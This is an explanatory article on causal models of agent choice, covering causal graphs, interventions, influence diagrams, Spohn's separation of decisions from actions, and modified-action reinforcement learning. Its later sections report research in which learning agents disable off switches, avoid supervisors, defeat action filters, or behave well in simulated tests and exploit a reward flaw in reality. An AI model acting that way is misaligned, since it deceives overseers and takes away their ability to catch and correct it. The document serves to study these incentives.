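# How decisions cause actions in AI agents: causal models of choice

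## How is an agent's choice drawn in a causal graph?

A causal model of an agent is a diagram, usually accompanied by equations, that shows what the agent's choice depends on and what the choice causes. The agent may be a person or a firm. In much recent work it is an AI system, such as a program that uses a language model to read a request and then either replies at once or first calls a tool like a search engine. Researchers use these models to predict what an agent will do when its surroundings change and to explain what it has already done.

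The models draw on two fields. Decision analysis, the applied study of choice under uncertainty, contributed a compact way of drawing a decision problem. Causal inference, which developed across statistics, philosophy and computer science, contributed a precise account of the difference between observing that something happened and making it happen. That difference is important for agents because an agent chooses based on what it knows, so its choice is evidence about the situation as well as a cause of what happens next.

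Suppose, for example, that an AI agent handles requests, each of which has a 0.4 probability of needing a lookup, such as yesterday's exchange rate. The agent can see whether a request needs one. If it calls its lookup tool, it always gets the right answer. A right answer is worth 1, but the time and money spent on the call reduce the payoff by 0.2, to 0.8. If the agent answers directly, its payoff is 1 when the request needed no lookup and 0 when it did.

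### Causal graphs and structural causal models

A causal graph consists of variables, called nodes, and arrows. Each arrow runs from a direct cause (a "parent") to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it started. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that the arrows are causal because an external intervention on a node affects its descendants, meaning everything downstream of it, but not its ancestors. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm prompts a call from the security company. Setting off the alarm by hand leads to the call but does not cause a burglary.

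The tool-call example needs four variables:

- L, whether the request needs a lookup;
- D, what the agent does about it, call or answer;
- R, whether the reply is right (1) or wrong (0);
- U, the utility, or how well things turn out by the agent's own standard.

L has an arrow into D because the agent sees what kind of request it has. L and D both have arrows into R. R has an arrow into U, and so does D, because a call costs something.

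The arrows show only which variables depend directly on which. To get numbers from the graph, one must also specify how each variable depends on its parents, and the most informative way to do so is a structural causal model. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) takes its definition of these models from Pearl. A structural causal model has modelled variables, background factors that the modeller leaves unexplained, a function for each modelled variable, and a probability distribution over the background factors, which are independent of one another. Each function calculates a variable's value from its parents and that variable's background factor, so all the randomness in the model comes from the background factors.

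Suppose for the moment that the agent follows a fixed rule, to call the tool when the request needs a lookup and otherwise to answer. Let E be a random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then the whole model is four lines:

- L = yes if E is below 0.4, otherwise no
- D = call if L = yes, otherwise answer
- R = 0 if L = yes and D = answer, otherwise 1
- U = R − 0.2 if D = call, otherwise U = R

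Drawing a value of E and then working down the list gives one complete run of the agent. The average of U over many runs is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.92.

### Conditioning and intervening

There are two ways to ask how well the agent does when it answers directly, and they have different answers.

One is to condition on D = answer, which means learning that the agent answered and revising one's beliefs about everything else to match, including the causes of D. In practice, one keeps the runs in which the agent answered and discards the rest. Suppose 400 of 1,000 requests need a lookup. Under the rule above, the agent calls the tool on those 400 and answers the other 600 correctly. So the expected utility given that the agent answered, E[U | D = answer], is 1.

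The other way is to intervene with do(D = answer), which sets D from outside. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) describes this operation in the graph as deleting every arrow into D and forcing its value. In the structural causal model, the intervention replaces the second line with "D = answer" and leaves the other three unchanged. The agent then answers all thousand requests, including the 400 that it would have looked up, and gets those 400 wrong. The expected utility under do(D = answer) is 0.6.

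The formulas show where the gap comes from. Both quantities are weighted averages of the same two payoffs for answering, 1 when the request needs no lookup and 0 when it does:

- E[U | D = answer] = P(L = no | D = answer) × 1 + P(L = yes | D = answer) × 0
- E[U | do(D = answer)] = P(L = no) × 1 + P(L = yes) × 0

Conditioning on an answer and forcing one differ only in the weights they give to easy and hard requests. This agent answers only easy requests unless forced, so conditioning on an answer puts all the weight on easy requests. Forcing an answer gives no information about the request, so the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Because L is a common cause of D and U, conditioning on D makes L's influence on U look like an effect of D.

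An operator who missed this could see in her log that direct answers score 1 on average and tool calls score 0.8, conclude that answering directly is better, and order the agent always to do so. Its average score would then drop from 0.92 to 0.6. More data of the same kind would not help her, because the log contains no runs in which the agent directly answered a request that needed a lookup. The 0.6 comes from the third line of the model, which she would have to know already or learn by experiment.

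The same trap has long existed outside AI. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1994, online 2013) gives the example of smoking and lung cancer. If smoking causes the cancer, taking up smoking raises a person's risk. If instead a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke, smokers will still have more cancer than other people, but taking up smoking won't raise anyone's risk.

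The size of the gap between conditioning and intervening depends on how the agent chooses. If it tossed a coin, its choice would be independent of L, and both would give 0.6. If it misjudged one request in ten of each kind, it would answer 540 easy requests and 40 hard ones in a thousand, and the conditional figure would be 540/580, or about 0.93. Under do(D = answer), the figure is 0.6 in every case, because the intervention removes whatever rule the agent had. There is no gap for the tool call, because calling yields 0.8 on every request.

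Because the model consists of functions, it also determines what would have happened in a single run had the agent chosen differently. If the agent called the tool, the request must have needed a lookup, so answering directly would have been wrong and earned a utility of 0. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sorts causal questions into three layers, called seeing, doing and imagining. Answering directly has a different value in each: 1 for seeing, which covers the runs in which the agent did answer; 0.6 for doing, where somebody makes it answer every time; and 0 for imagining that it had answered in the runs where it called the tool.

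A do-operation is harder to carry out in the world than to write down, because it has to change one variable and affect the others only through that variable. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter imagine testing whether wealth makes people happy by giving someone a large sum of money and telling him it is stolen. For most people, this is not a clean intervention on wealth, because knowing the money is stolen affects their happiness directly. Similarly, an engineer who wants to force an agent to answer directly might delete the tool's description from its instructions. If the shorter instructions also change how carefully the agent answers, she has not performed do(D = answer) and should not expect 0.6.

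Some graphs include the intervention as a node. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) follows the statistician Philip Dawid in drawing it as a box with a single arrow pointing to the variable it acts on. One setting of the box lets the variable depend on its usual causes. The other settings can remove the influence of those causes or make the variable depend on something new.

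### From influence diagrams to causal influence diagrams

So far the agent has been another mechanism that follows a fixed rule, like the alarm. A decision analyst starts before anyone has chosen a rule and asks which one to adopt. An influence diagram represents the decision at that stage.

According to the *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to value the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting there. Decision trees, the usual tool, have a branch for every way events might go, and the region had too many possible scenarios to fit in one. Ronald Howard and James Matheson turned the diagrams into a general method in the late 1970s. Their founding paper, *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), presented a way to describe a decision problem that a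 computer could process and people without technical training could read. It was a 1981 technical report that readers had to track down for themselves until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it 24 years later (Horvitz, 2005, *From the Guest Editor*).

An influence diagram has three kinds of node. Chance nodes, usually ovals, stand for things the agent does not choose. Decision nodes, usually squares, stand for the agent's choices. Utility nodes, often diamonds, stand for what the agent is trying to maximize. In the example, L and R are chance nodes, D is the decision node and U is the utility node.

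An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which marks something the agent knows when it chooses. The link from L to D is there because the agent sees what kind of request it has. Without the link, L would still affect whether the reply is right, but the agent would have to choose without knowing L. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention for an AI that answers questions about the weather. The AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, so these have arrows into its decision node. Sunshine affects the measurements but no instrument reports it, so it has no such arrow, and the AI can only infer it. An information link cannot start from anything downstream of the decision. The agent cannot look at R before choosing D, because an arrow from R to D would close a loop.

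In Howard and Matheson's diagrams, an arrow between chance nodes meant that one was relevant to the probability of the other, and the absence of an arrow meant that they were independent. The arrows did not have to be causal. Heckerman and Shachter report that decision analysts avoided talk of causes, largely because they lacked a precise definition, and use a bet on a coin to show how the probabilistic and causal readings can differ. A gambler bets on heads or tails, a fair coin is tossed, and the gambler wins or loses. If the diagram leaves out the coin, it needs no arrow from the bet to the win, because the chance of winning is one half whatever the bet. Yet on any given toss, the bet determines whether the gambler wins. An ordinary influence diagram can therefore lack an arrow where there is an effect. It can also have an arrow between two variables that don't affect each other, if they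 share a cause that the analyst has left out.

They fixed this with the causal influence diagram, which requires that a node's value not depend on the agent's decision once the node's parents are held fixed. The coin diagram meets this condition only if it has an arrow from the bet to the win. In later work on AI agents, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues note that the older literature often applied the causal condition only downstream of decisions, whereas every arrow in their own diagrams represents a causal relationship. This stricter requirement is useful when someone changes the agent's environment. For example, if only one request in ten now needs a lookup, the modeller changes only the line for L and finds that always answering now yields 0.9, while always calling still yields 0.8.

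### The policy as the missing function

A causal influence diagram is only a graph. Its structural version, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues call a structural causal influence model, adds functions and background factors as before, except that the decision node has no function. In the example, the modeller writes functions for L, R and U but not for D.

A policy fills the blank. In general a policy contains one decision rule for each decision node, and a decision rule assigns a choice, or probabilities of choices, to whatever the agent might observe at that node. With a single decision node the policy and the decision rule are the same thing. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, say that the policy "specifies the missing structural function", and once it has done so the result is an ordinary structural causal model. Conditioning, intervening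 and asking about single runs then all work as they did above. (Some later diagrams also draw the rule itself, as a mechanism node.)

For the tool-calling agent there are four policies that involve no randomness:

| Policy | Utility if the request needs a lookup (probability 0.4) | Utility if it does not (probability 0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call only when needed | 0.8 | 1 | 0.92 |
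| Always call | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always answer | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Call only when not needed | 0 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

The agent finds the best policy by comparing its options separately for each thing it might see. It compares 0.8 for calling with 0 for answering when a request needs a lookup, and 0.8 with 1 when it does not. Each comparison is between the interventions do(D = call) and do(D = answer), with L already known. Once L is known, nothing else in this model affects both the choice and the outcome, so the agent avoids the confounding that misled the operator when she used her log.

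Because the line for D is blank, we can add or remove information links without changing any other part of the model. If we remove the link from L to D, the agent must treat all requests alike, and the best it can do is call every time, for a utility of 0.8. Seeing the request is therefore worth 0.92 − 0.8 = 0.12 to the agent. Everitt and colleagues call an observation "material" when removing its link lowers the best attainable utility. Their related idea of a response incentive concerns which variables every optimal policy must react to.

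The blank also lets us predict what a system will do without looking inside it. If the agent is good at getting what its utility node describes, it will end up with the policy in the first row of the table. Carey and colleagues acknowledge that such predictions are imperfect and assume the system is "smart enough" to do what serves its goals. A real language model may misjudge whether it needs a lookup. The predicted policy is then wrong, and we have to fill the blank with the model's actual decision rule, including its mistakes.

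Each of the two constant policies gives the same model as an intervention. If the agent's policy is always to answer, its decision rule is "D = answer", and intervening with do(D = answer) sets the same equation. The two models have the same equations, and both give 0.6. The diagram doesn't show whether the agent settled on answering or someone else forced it to, because its one square stands for both the decision and the action that follows from it.

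## What is the difference between a decision and the action it produces?

A decision is the event or state in which an agent settles on what to do, and the action is what the agent then does. The decision can come long before the action. A person can decide in March where to go in August, and a program can write a tool call into its plan several steps before issuing it. Since the decision comes first and causes the action, a causal graph can give each its own node.

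Most causal graphs don't distinguish a decision from the action it produces. Wolfgang Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, complains that researchers draw a square for what the agent does and then call it a "decision" or "choice" node, so that the distinction is "blurred right from the beginning". The same complaint appears on the web page of his later research project at the University of Konstanz, *Reflexive Decision & Game Theory*. The distinction matters because a decision can have effects that the action doesn't have, and a graph with only one square for both has no proper place for them.

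### Reflexive decision graphs

Spohn's remedy has three kinds of node: squares for actions, triangles for decisions and circles for everything else, which he calls occurrences. The arrows are causal and always run from earlier to later. Such a graph is a reflexive decision graph if it meets two conditions:

- each action node has exactly one decision node as its only parent;
- each decision node has at least one action node among its children.

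He calls these graphs reflexive because an agent using one thinks about its own decisions as causes, as well as about its actions and surroundings.

In the tool-call example, D now stands for the decision alone, and a new node A stands for the action. The information link still runs from L (whether the request needs a lookup) to D. An arrow runs from D to A, and the arrows to R and U now start at A instead of D. The model has one new equation, A = D, and the agent's policy still supplies the equation for D.

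In an earlier paper on games, Spohn argued that an action should have only one parent because rational decision theory allows it only one cause, the agent's subjective state. What the agent has seen or wants can affect its action only by affecting that state. The values of his decision nodes are therefore whole states of mind, made up of beliefs and desires that end in an intention, rather than just choices such as "call". Spohn (2025) relies on this broad view of decisions in *Reflective choice*, where he argues that a strategy in the most general sense depends on the agent's changed decision situations and not on external events. For the examples here, we only need to record which action the agent settles on.

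The single parent also means that nobody decides twice about the same action, which sounds false. Spohn considers a woman who sincerely promises to marry a man and two weeks later, just as firmly, no longer wants to. He grants that she decided twice. But his graphs represent the agent's own view of its situation, and he holds that an agent that expects to decide again later has not yet decided. An engineer who models an agent from outside can't use that argument, but she can still keep to the definition by drawing the state that finally produced the action as the triangle and any earlier, abandoned plan as a circle.

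Spohn then considers three ways of making the definition stricter and rejects them all.

A single decision can produce several actions. For example, an agent might make one decision to look up an exchange rate and then convert a price. In the causal diagram, the triangle for that decision has arrows to two squares, one for each action. Allowing only one action per decision would rule out deciding on a whole course of action at once, which is sometimes wise.

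Spohn rejects the proposal that a decision must come immediately before the action. He says that he often goes to bed with a plan that he simply carries out the next morning, and that people fix their holidays months ahead, and he counts both as real decisions.

A decision can have effects other than actions. People read one another's intentions from faces and gestures as well as from what they do, and Spohn finds people who give nothing away except through their actions "somehow eerie". He says that his whole argument depends on the possibility of such side effects. His main example is a machine that detects intentions.

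### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983), a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention at midnight, the billionaire pays her by ten the next morning. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, and she is free to change her mind. The contract rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or arranging a penalty for herself if she doesn't drink.

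In Spohn's version, the reward is 10,000 dollars, the illness lasts a few hours and the drinking time is noon. Suppose she would pay 500 dollars to avoid the illness. What she should do depends on when she decides.

Suppose she decides only at noon, with the glass in front of her. The graph falls into two separate pieces:

- scanner reading → reward
- decision → drinking → illness

Let p be the probability that the scanner found an intention to drink. She can expect 10,000p − 500 dollars if she decides to drink and 10,000p dollars if she decides not to. Not drinking is better by 500 dollars whatever p is, because her decision at noon cannot change the scanner's reading. If she can foresee this at midnight, she will hardly intend to drink, and the scanner will find no such intention.

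Now suppose she decides before midnight. The decision has two children, and the pieces join up:

- decision → scanner reading → reward
- decision → drinking → illness

If the scanner never errs, deciding to drink brings 10,000 − 500 = 9,500 dollars and deciding not to drink brings nothing, so she should decide to drink and, at noon, drink. If the scanner is right with probability q whichever way she decides, drinking brings 10,000q − 500 dollars on average and not drinking brings 10,000(1 − q). Drinking is therefore better whenever q is above 0.525, which is only slightly better than chance.

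She would do even better if she decided to drink, collected the reward and then didn't drink, an outcome worth the full 10,000 dollars. In the early-decision graph, this requires an intervention on the action alone, do(drinking = no), that leaves the decision unchanged. A friend could do this by knocking the glass out of her hand. She can't plan it herself, because the decision to drink is the only parent of her drinking. Kavka makes the same point without graphs, saying that someone who plans to change her mind after midnight doesn't intend to drink and "at most" intends to intend it.

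A graph with a single node for the decision and the action can't properly represent a decision made before the action. If the graph has no arrow from drinking to the scanner reading, nothing the agent chooses affects the reward. If it has that arrow, the arrow runs backwards in time, from drinking at noon to the reading at the previous midnight. With a separate node for the decision, every arrow runs forwards in time.

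### Can anyone decide that early?

Kavka would not accept that the woman can get rich in the way the early-decision graph shows. He regards intentions as dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. The woman has an excellent reason to intend to drink, but she has no reason to drink and a good reason not to. So she can't form the intention, or can form it only with extreme difficulty, just as she can't believe something merely because someone offers to pay her to believe it.

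One commenter on *reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, generalizes the objection, arguing that a person who "commits" today still has to choose tomorrow whether to follow through. On this view, the earlier commitment is only a suggestion, and the real decision always happens at the time of action. The commenter adds that Spohn assumes without argument that people can bind themselves in advance.

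Spohn replies that having decided includes intending to keep to the decision until the time comes and refusing to reconsider it. It even excludes the thought that one might reconsider, so someone who stops to weigh things up again hadn't decided. A woman who has decided in this sense walks into the room at noon and empties the glass, or tries as hard as she physically can, "without wasting any further thought".

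This makes the early-decision graph consistent, but it doesn't show that anyone can get into the state the graph describes. Spohn's everyday examples don't show this either, though they do establish that a decision can come long before its action. The person who planned a holiday in March still wants it in August, so the reason for the decision remains when it is time to act. The woman with the toxin no longer has a reason to act by noon, and she knew at midnight that this would happen. Whether a person can keep to a decision after losing the reason for it is a question about human psychology, and Spohn allows that someone in the puzzle might find it difficult.

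Other commenters in the same thread defend early decisions. One describes being tired partway through a planned 100 miles and relying on an earlier resolve to finish. The sceptic answers that the real choice came at the resting place. The first commenter also argues that the puzzle's assumptions conflict. A machine can read the intention at midnight only if something already fixes what the agent will do, but the argument against drinking requires that nothing does. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, finds a similar conflict. His mathematical model recommends a course of action that he considers irrational, and he takes this failure as a clue to what intentions are.

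The difficulty is much smaller for a program. A commenter in the thread sketches one that searches its memory for an earlier decision about the present circumstances, returns that decision if it finds one, and otherwise works out a new one. This program decides early in Spohn's full sense, because it has no step for reconsidering. If it worked out its choice afresh each time, it would decide late, and the stored choice would be one more thing that might influence it. We can tell which kind of program we have by removing the reason for the choice after the program has stored it, and seeing whether the program still acts on the stored choice.

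### When one node is enough

The second node is often unnecessary. Modellers can safely use a single square when the action always matches the decision and nothing except the action depends directly on the decision.

Both do(D = call) and do(A = call) make the action a call, the first through the equation A = D and the second by replacing that equation. No other equation contains D, so every downstream variable gets the same inputs in both cases. Upstream variables, such as L, keep their usual values. The only difference is in D, which the intervention on A leaves as the agent had it. In the original tool-call example, expected utility is 0.6 whether we make the agent decide to answer or make it answer, and 0.8 whether we make it decide to call or make it call.

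If the action doesn't always match the decision, as might happen when another program blocks some calls, setting the decision doesn't guarantee the action. Even when they always match, setting the decision can have different effects from setting the action. For example, an agent might make a single decision that settles both whether to look up an exchange rate and whether to convert a price. Setting that decision changes both actions, while forcing the lookup changes only the lookup, and the agent still converts the price or not as it had decided.

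Spohn gives an example of a side effect that isn't an action, using a variant of the story about smoking and the gene. The desire to smoke itself causes lung cancer, by a route that doesn't involve smoking. Smokers would then get more lung cancer than other people, but taking away everyone's cigarettes wouldn't prevent any of it, because only removing the desire would help.

### A scheduler that reads the decision

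The same thing can happen to the tool-calling agent. Suppose it shares its computers with many other agents, and a program called a scheduler allocates computing capacity. The scheduler reads the agent's decision as soon as the agent reaches it. If the decision is to call the tool, the scheduler reserves capacity before the agent issues the call. The reservation lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1, even if the agent doesn't use it, and the call lowers the payoff by another 0.1. A call without a reservation has to wait, and the delay lowers the payoff by a further 0.3.

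Let S be the reservation. The model is now:

- L = yes with probability 0.4, otherwise no
- D = call if L = yes, otherwise answer
- S = reserved if D = call, otherwise not reserved
- A = D
- R = 0 if L = yes and A = answer, otherwise 1
- U = R, minus 0.1 if S = reserved, minus 0.1 if A = call, minus another 0.3 if A = call and S = not reserved

When nobody interferes, every call has its reservation and costs 0.2 in total, as it did before. The agent's average utility is still 0.92.

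Under do(D = call), the agent decides to call on every request, the scheduler reserves capacity every time, and the utility is always 0.8. Under do(A = call), something else issues the call while the agent goes on deciding as usual. On the 40 percent of requests that need a lookup, the agent has also decided to call, so the utility is 0.8. On the other 60 percent, the agent has decided to answer, so the scheduler reserves no capacity, the call waits, and the utility is 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6. The average utility is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68.

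The two interventions also give different expected utilities for answering. Under do(D = answer), the scheduler reserves nothing and the expected utility is 0.6, as before. Under do(A = answer), the scheduler still reserves capacity for the hard requests. The agent gets those requests wrong and wastes the reservations, so each hard request has a utility of −0.1 and the expected utility falls to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.1) = 0.56.

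| | Expected utility when we set the decision | Expected utility when we set the action |
|---|---|---|
| Call | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Answer | 0.6 | 0.56 |

An engineer who asks what would happen if the agent always called its tool must therefore say how she would make it do so. If she gets the agent to decide on a call every time and changes nothing else, she can expect 0.8. If she adds code that issues the call whatever the agent has decided, she can expect 0.68. A graph with one square gives 0.8 for both plans, which is wrong for the second. It also needs an arrow from the call to a reservation that came before the call. Spohn treats such backward arrows as a sign that the modeller has left out a common cause, which here is the decision.

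She couldn't detect the problem from her records of ordinary runs. The agent's decision, the reservation and the call agree on every request, so apart from their timing, the records would look the same whether the scheduler responds to the decision or to the call. To find out which it responds to, she must make the decision and the call differ on some requests and see which one the reservation follows.

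### Decisions as interventions on a separate variable

Heckerman and Shachter also distinguish a choice from what it controls, but differently. Their decision variables stand for the acts available to a decision maker, and all other variables are chance variables. For a chance variable x, they define an atomic intervention as a separate decision variable with an "idle" value and a "set" value for each value x can take. Choosing "idle" leaves x to its usual causes, while choosing a "set" value fixes x and must affect other variables only through x. Then do(A = call) amounts to choosing "set to call" for A's intervention variable.

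Many decisions are not atomic interventions. In one example, a doctor decides whether to recommend a treatment, and the patient then takes it or doesn't. Some patients follow the advice, some do the opposite, and others would take or refuse the treatment whatever the doctor said. In this model, the recommendation affects recovery only through whether the patient takes the treatment, so it acts directly on that variable alone. It still isn't atomic, because it doesn't fix what the patient does.

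Other ways of getting him to take the treatment may not work like a recommendation. A small payment might, but he could spend a large one on better health care and recover for that reason. If the drug itself works, giving it to him secretly affects his recovery only through the treatment. If it works only as a placebo, giving it secretly won't cure him, because he has to believe he is being treated.

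In Heckerman and Shachter's framework, nothing causes a decision, because it is under the decision maker's control. Spohn's decision nodes, the triangles, can have parents, as D does in the tool-call example. Heckerman and Shachter's decision variables are suited to representing an engineer's choices about how to act on the agent, while Spohn's are suited to representing the state inside the agent that she may want to act on. The two kinds can be used together, with one atomic intervention available to the engineer on D and another on A. The table above compares these interventions.

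Heckerman and Shachter also make causation relative to the available decisions. In the simplest case, x is a cause of y if the available choices can change y, but only when x changes too. Oddly, this means that two things that always change together cause each other. In their example of a bet on a coin, matching the coin and winning cause each other, since no choice of bet can change one without the other. The symmetry disappears if the person tossing the coin might cheat, because then the gambler can match the coin and still lose.

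The same applies to the call and the reservation. If the agent's own decision is the only one available, each counts as a cause of the other, and a single square for both the decision and the action gives the right utility for every available choice. Once the engineer can override the call, she can hold it fixed while the agent's decision varies, and the reservation will still vary with the decision, so the call no longer counts as a cause of the reservation. The single square then assigns a utility of 0.8 to an override that will yield 0.68.

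## What follows when the action carried out is not the one decided on?

The action carried out can differ from the one an agent decided on either because something outside the agent changes it, as when a safety filter blocks a tool call, or because the agent notices what it is about to do and does something else. An outside change matters most for an agent that learns, because it can alter what the agent decides next time. When the agent overrides itself, the action it was about to take can be useful evidence, because hidden facts about the situation may have influenced that first choice.

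### When something outside the agent changes the action

Suppose a filter blocks half of the tool-calling agent's calls at random and sends a direct answer instead. On a request that needs a lookup, executing a call is still worth 0.8, but deciding to call is now worth 0.4 on average. An agent that learns from its own results learns 0.8 if its records contain the executed action and 0.4 if they contain the decision.

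This kind of learning is called reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to get more of them. Researchers usually model its surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the current state at each step and acts. The state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. A discount factor γ, below 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

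*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) adds one function to this model and calls the result a Modified-Action Markov Decision Process. The function, P_A(a | π, s), gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nothing interferes, it equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy gives to a, and the model is an ordinary Markov decision process. If a safety rule forbids some actions, the function sets their probabilities to 0 and scales up the rest. For example, suppose a policy calls a search tool with probability 0.5, answers with probability 0.3 and deletes a file with probability 0.2. If deletion is forbidden, the agent calls the tool with probability 0.625 and answers with probability 0.375.

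Because P_A takes the whole policy as its input, the change to the action can depend on what the agent would do in other states. For example, a supervisor might test the agent in a simulation, or examine the activations inside its neural network, and let it proceed only if satisfied. The same function can describe a robot's damaged motor or the errors from compressing a network to run on cheaper hardware. In a causal graph, the executed action then has a cause besides the agent's decision. Spohn's rule that an action's only parent is the decision can still hold for the action the agent issues, but the executed action needs a separate node downstream.

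An agent could learn to avoid such changes in two ways. It could steer towards states where changes are less likely, for instance by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt say an algorithm that favours such policies has an adversarial state incentive. The agent could also avoid a change at the current step, by picking actions that don't trigger the filter or by having a policy that only looks harmless on inspection. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial policy incentive. They cite an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the filter on its actions.

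A causal influence diagram shows whether each incentive is possible if it includes a mechanism node for P_A with an arrow into the policy. An algorithm has an incentive to adapt only if P_A affects some reward by two routes, one through the policy and one that bypasses it. A policy incentive is possible if the routes first meet before the one through the policy reaches any state, and a state incentive is possible if they first meet at a state or later.

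### Which learning algorithms adapt?

Whether an agent adapts to having its actions modified depends on what its learning algorithm ends up optimizing. In an ordinary Markov decision process, several objectives lead to the same best policies, so it makes little difference which one an algorithm uses. These objectives can lead to different policies when something modifies the agent's actions.

Evolution strategies have the simplest objective. They try many variants of a policy, measure the total reward each one receives and move towards the better ones. They therefore maximize the reward the agent actually receives, including the effects of any modifications to its actions. A variant that gets around the supervisor receives more reward, so the search favours it, and these algorithms have both incentives.

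The other algorithms that Langlois and Everitt analyse estimate a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from executing action a in state s and then carrying on. In each state, the agent learns to pick the action with the highest value. The algorithms differ in what they assume about carrying on:

- Q-learning assumes that the best available action will be executed at the next step.
- Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, whether or not that action is executed.
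- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that is in fact executed.

For Q-learning, the values satisfy the equation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next action a′. P_A does not appear in this equation, so the solution is the same with modifications as without them. The agent ends up with the policy that would be best if all its choices went through. Virtual Sarsa replaces the maximum with an average over the agent's own policy and ends up with the same values. Neither algorithm has either incentive.

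Empirical Sarsa adapts only partly to modifications of its actions. It learns its values from executed actions, so they reflect future modifications. But the agent chooses the current action with the highest value as if that action could not be modified. The algorithm therefore has a state incentive but no policy incentive. In some environments its equations have no solution, so it is not guaranteed to converge.

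The convergence proofs assume that every action is executed in every state again and again. A filter that always blocks some action violates this assumption, and the agent never finds out what the action would have done. Occasional random choices may not help, because they pass through the same filter.

Jan Leike and colleagues found in 2017 that Sarsa adapts to modifications but Q-learning does not. They suggested that this was because Sarsa is "on-policy", meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, whereas Q-learning learns about the best policy while following another. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it is on-policy but ignores modifications.

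### Three experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in an environment where a supervisor checks the agent by simulation. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10 percent of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In simulation, completing earns 0 and exploiting earns 1. In reality, completing earns 2 and exploiting earns 3. Aborting earns −3 in either. Whenever the agent enters reality, the supervisor runs its policy on the simulated task and, if the policy exploits the flaw there, changes the agent's real action to "abort".

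Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards in the last column follow from the payoffs.

| Algorithm | Chooses | Selects in simulation | Selects in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
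| Evolution strategies | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa produced agents that chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor changed their action to "abort" every time. Empirical Sarsa produced an agent that avoided reality because the supervisor would stop it there. It would have earned more reward by choosing reality and completing the task honestly everywhere, which earns 1.8 on average. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality.

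Langlois and Everitt compare this last policy to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well during testing so that its supervisor will let it act where more is at stake. They say the agents with the lowest reward are arguably the best to have, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

The other two experiments used small grid worlds adapted from Leike and colleagues, in which the agent has to walk to a goal. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on the way unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. (Virtual Sarsa's result for the off switch is less certain,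 because some of its runs went back and forth between strategies.)

So an algorithm that ignores a supervisor's interference also ignores damage the agent does to itself. A designer can get the good behaviour in both worlds by choosing which action to record. If the designer records the move the drunk agent selected, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of how the world responds to that move, and learns to avoid the whisky. If the designer records the executed action when the supervisor steps in, Q-learning still ignores the off switch. This works only when the modification depends only on what the policy does in the current state, so it wouldn't work for the supervisor who runs simulations.

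These results refute the claim that reinforcement learning always produces agents that maximize reward. They don't show how an agent built on a large neural network would respond, because the environments are tiny and the convergence proofs are for algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action.

### Patients who don't follow the recommendation

The same question about records arises in medicine, where a patient may not take the treatment that an algorithm recommends. Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, study this as a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options whose payoffs the chooser learns by trying them. Each time, the algorithm recommends a treatment, then observes which treatment the patient took and the result. It can credit the result to the recommended treatment or to the treatment taken, or it can count the result only when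 the two match.

Crediting each outcome to the treatment the patient actually took works well if treatments affect everyone alike and nobody does the opposite of what the algorithm recommends. But it can make a harmful treatment look good. In one simulation, half the patients are rich and always take the treatment, and half are poor and take it only when it is recommended. The treatment lowers everyone's chance of a good result by 0.25, from 1 to 0.75 for the rich and from 0.5 to 0.25 for the poor. If the algorithm recommends it half the time, all of the rich and half of the poor take it, and on average about 58 percent of them do well. Those who don't take it are all poor, and 50 percent of them do well, so the treatment seems to help.

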